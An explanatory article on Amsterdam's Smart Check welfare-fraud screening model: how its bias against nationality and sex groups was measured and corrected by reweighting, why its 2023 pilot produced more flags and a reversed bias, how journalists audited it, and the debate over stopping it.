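A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong was much more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one, but a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. A difference in base rates caused this conflict, as it did in the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS. The table implies that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones had a positive label. How much of that difference was real depends on how fair the labels were.

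The city's measure can hide unequal risks, because a group with fewer blameless members has fewer people whom the model can wrongly flag. If the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged had fallen to 13.70%, the city would have counted the model as fair. But a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch one.

The first model failed even by the city's measure, wrongly flagging non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before bringing in a model, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

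### The correction

The team knew the project would end if it couldn't remove the bias. It reweighted the training records so that positive labels counted less for people with non-Western nationalities and more for people with Western ones, and did the reverse for negative labels. In testing, this nearly closed the gap in false positive shares. The model also seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications worth checking.

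Reweighting made other disparities worse, which the city's chosen measure didn't show. The gap in how often flags were mistaken grew substantially. The first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that disparity. The city hadn't noticed it because it never tested for parenthood.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the corrected model could still be unfair to overlapping groups, such as migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The city had a few thousand training cases, too few to check many of these combinations reliably.

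Reweighting did not make the model itself harder to explain. The finished model could still show which features had raised a person's score. Smart Check is therefore evidence against the claim that correcting a model for fairness must make its decisions harder to understand.

### Who could object before it went live?

People the model would affect objected early. In late 2021 the city presented its plans to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. After further meetings, the council concluded in March 2022 that the project should stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of age and to a lack of democratic control.

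The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. The recipients had enough influence to change the model's inputs, but not to decide whether there should be a model. Other bodies the city consulted approved the project, including the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission (of which Çapkurt is vice-chair) and the consulting firm Deloitte.

Amsterdam had been working on the Smart Check model for years before its elected council first heard about it in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, thought officials were informing the council rather than asking for its approval.

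The public could read about the model in the Algorithm Register, a national register of government algorithms. The *Researchworthiness* entry lists the types of data the model used and describes the human checks. It also claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do. The city wrote this before the pilot. The entry now marks the model as out of use, but still makes both claims and doesn't mention the pilot's results.

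Applicants learned about the algorithm from the application form and could opt out. Nobody did, but this is weak evidence that they approved, because someone who urgently needs welfare may not want to draw attention to themselves by refusing a fraud check.

It is also unclear whether the city told people why the model had flagged them. Çapkurt found nothing about this in the published documents, although the Netherlands' highest social security court requires authorities to be able to explain why they selected someone for extra checks. The city had chosen a model whose flags could be explained, and the employees who used the checklist saw the main reasons. An applicant who never received those reasons couldn't point out that, say, an old address was a clerical error.

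### The pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023, according to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam. Smart Check screened 1,582 real applications and flagged 408 (26%). Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased them, and that investigations were hardly more likely than before to find a problem.

The bias had also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

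The city's evaluation was more favourable. It concluded that the model selected cases more effectively than the manual process, that false positives had fallen, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no human results from the same period to compare it with.

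The city had a point that the evidence of bias was uncertain. If half the 408 flags were mistaken and the applicants were half men and half women, a 22% difference would mean that about 110 women and 90 men were wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight, even if the model treated men and women alike. The pilot could raise a suspicion of bias, but it was probably too small to confirm a bias of this size.

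### Why did the results change?

The excess of flags has a likely explanation. A model that learns from records in which half the cases are positive will expect about half of new cases to be positive too. Suppose that only 7% of applicants really warranted investigation. The odds of a positive case are then 7 to 93, instead of the 1 to 1 in the training data. A score of 0.56, which means odds of 56 to 44, has to shrink in the same proportion:

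(56/44) × (7/93) = 0.096, or a chance of about 9%

The city would then investigate people who had a 9% chance of a problem as if they had a 56% chance. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could easily have reduced the number of flags.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction may have overshot because the applicants of 2023 differed from those in the past records. This might explain the reversal for nationality, but not the one between men and women, because nobody had corrected the model for sex.

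The staff who checked the model's flags may also have influenced the results. Women and Dutch nationals, the groups that did worse in the pilot, were the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often. In both cases, staff judged which flags were mistakes. If they were quicker to clear women and Dutch applicants, those groups would appear to have more false positives under any screening method. But staff had judged the earlier test cases too, and in those the corrected model had shown little apparent bias by nationality. With so few flags, chance may have played a part.

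### What outsiders could check

Lighthouse Reports asked for Smart Check's code and documents in early 2023, and Amsterdam handed them over at once. The journalists had expected a long fight. In Rotterdam, they had spent over a year trying to obtain such material, and they got the training data only because the city sent it by accident, as Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) recounts.

Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests and officials ran them on the real data. The city returned counts of correct and mistaken flags for eight demographic splits, such as men versus women, before and after reweighting. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it knows of no earlier arrangement like this.

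The journalists had to trust the city not to alter the results, and they saw no sign that it had. But the city couldn't fully reproduce its earlier analysis, partly because it could no longer recreate the original split between training and test data. Some of its new figures differed from those in its bias report, though the conclusions were much the same.

Even so, the outside tests revealed the bias against parents that the city had missed. They were possible because the city had kept successive versions of the model and sorted its results by group to measure fairness. The city's work on fairness therefore also made it easier for outsiders to hold it to account.

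### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and hadn't shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination "with certainty". The council examined the evaluation, held a technical session on it and agreed with his decision the following April. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

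Some of the team had wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Çapkurt criticises Groot Wassink's standard because nobody can exclude bias with certainty, and the useful question is how much bias is acceptable. If the city had set a limit on bias before the pilot and worked out how many applications it needed to test the model against that limit, the results could have counted for or against the model. Without these steps, the results could not show that the model's bias was acceptable.

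Caseworkers could not have met the standard either, but the city went back to them even though it knew they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why we hold AI to a higher standard than people. Groot Wassink himself tells the council in a 2024 draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, that the city can't prevent bias in handling applications because everyone is biased.

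The letter proposes a sensible test, which is to check people at random as well as those whom staff suspect. But the Pulitzer Center found that by mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

Bias in the ordinary process can stay hidden for a long time. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that an internal analysis at the UWV, a national benefits agency, found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The board had the analysis for about ten months before journalists reported it.

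### Was the project wrong from the start?

The Participation Council's members agreed with the defenders that caseworkers discriminated. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, says they had always said so. They objected that the city had spent years on a better way to suspect people while recipients were struggling with living costs, paperwork and the city's distrust of them. IJmker thought the money might have paid for more staff to talk to recipients.

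The pilot supports the council's argument about proportion to some extent. If 3% of the 1,582 applications were fraudulent, that is about 47 people. Even if Smart Check had caught all of them, some 360 of the people it flagged would not have committed fraud. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if nobody corrects them. That is a good reason to check an application, but a phone call might work as well as an investigation.

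De Zwart's objection goes further, and improving the model would not answer it. He doubts that a government has the right to use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Amnesty International takes a similar view and wants risk profiling by public bodies banned, and halted immediately until the ban takes effect, according to van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*. But caseworkers who look for irregularities also draw on their experience of earlier applicants, so anyone who makes this objection needs to explain why a model's generalisations are worse. One possible reason is that a single model applies the same mistaken pattern to everybody.

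In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, partly agrees with Amnesty but thinks such systems could be acceptable in some cases if they are built properly. She adds that doing so is expensive and that the money may be better spent on preventing fraud.

De Zwart suggests that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A wrong flag would then lead to an unnecessary offer of help. But an algorithm meant to help people still needs accountability. Since 2022 the national benefits agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and offer them personal guidance. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the agency still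 hasn't entered this algorithm in the public register. In 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that colleagues who look for fraud could read the advisers' notes, so what parents said in confidence could be used against them.
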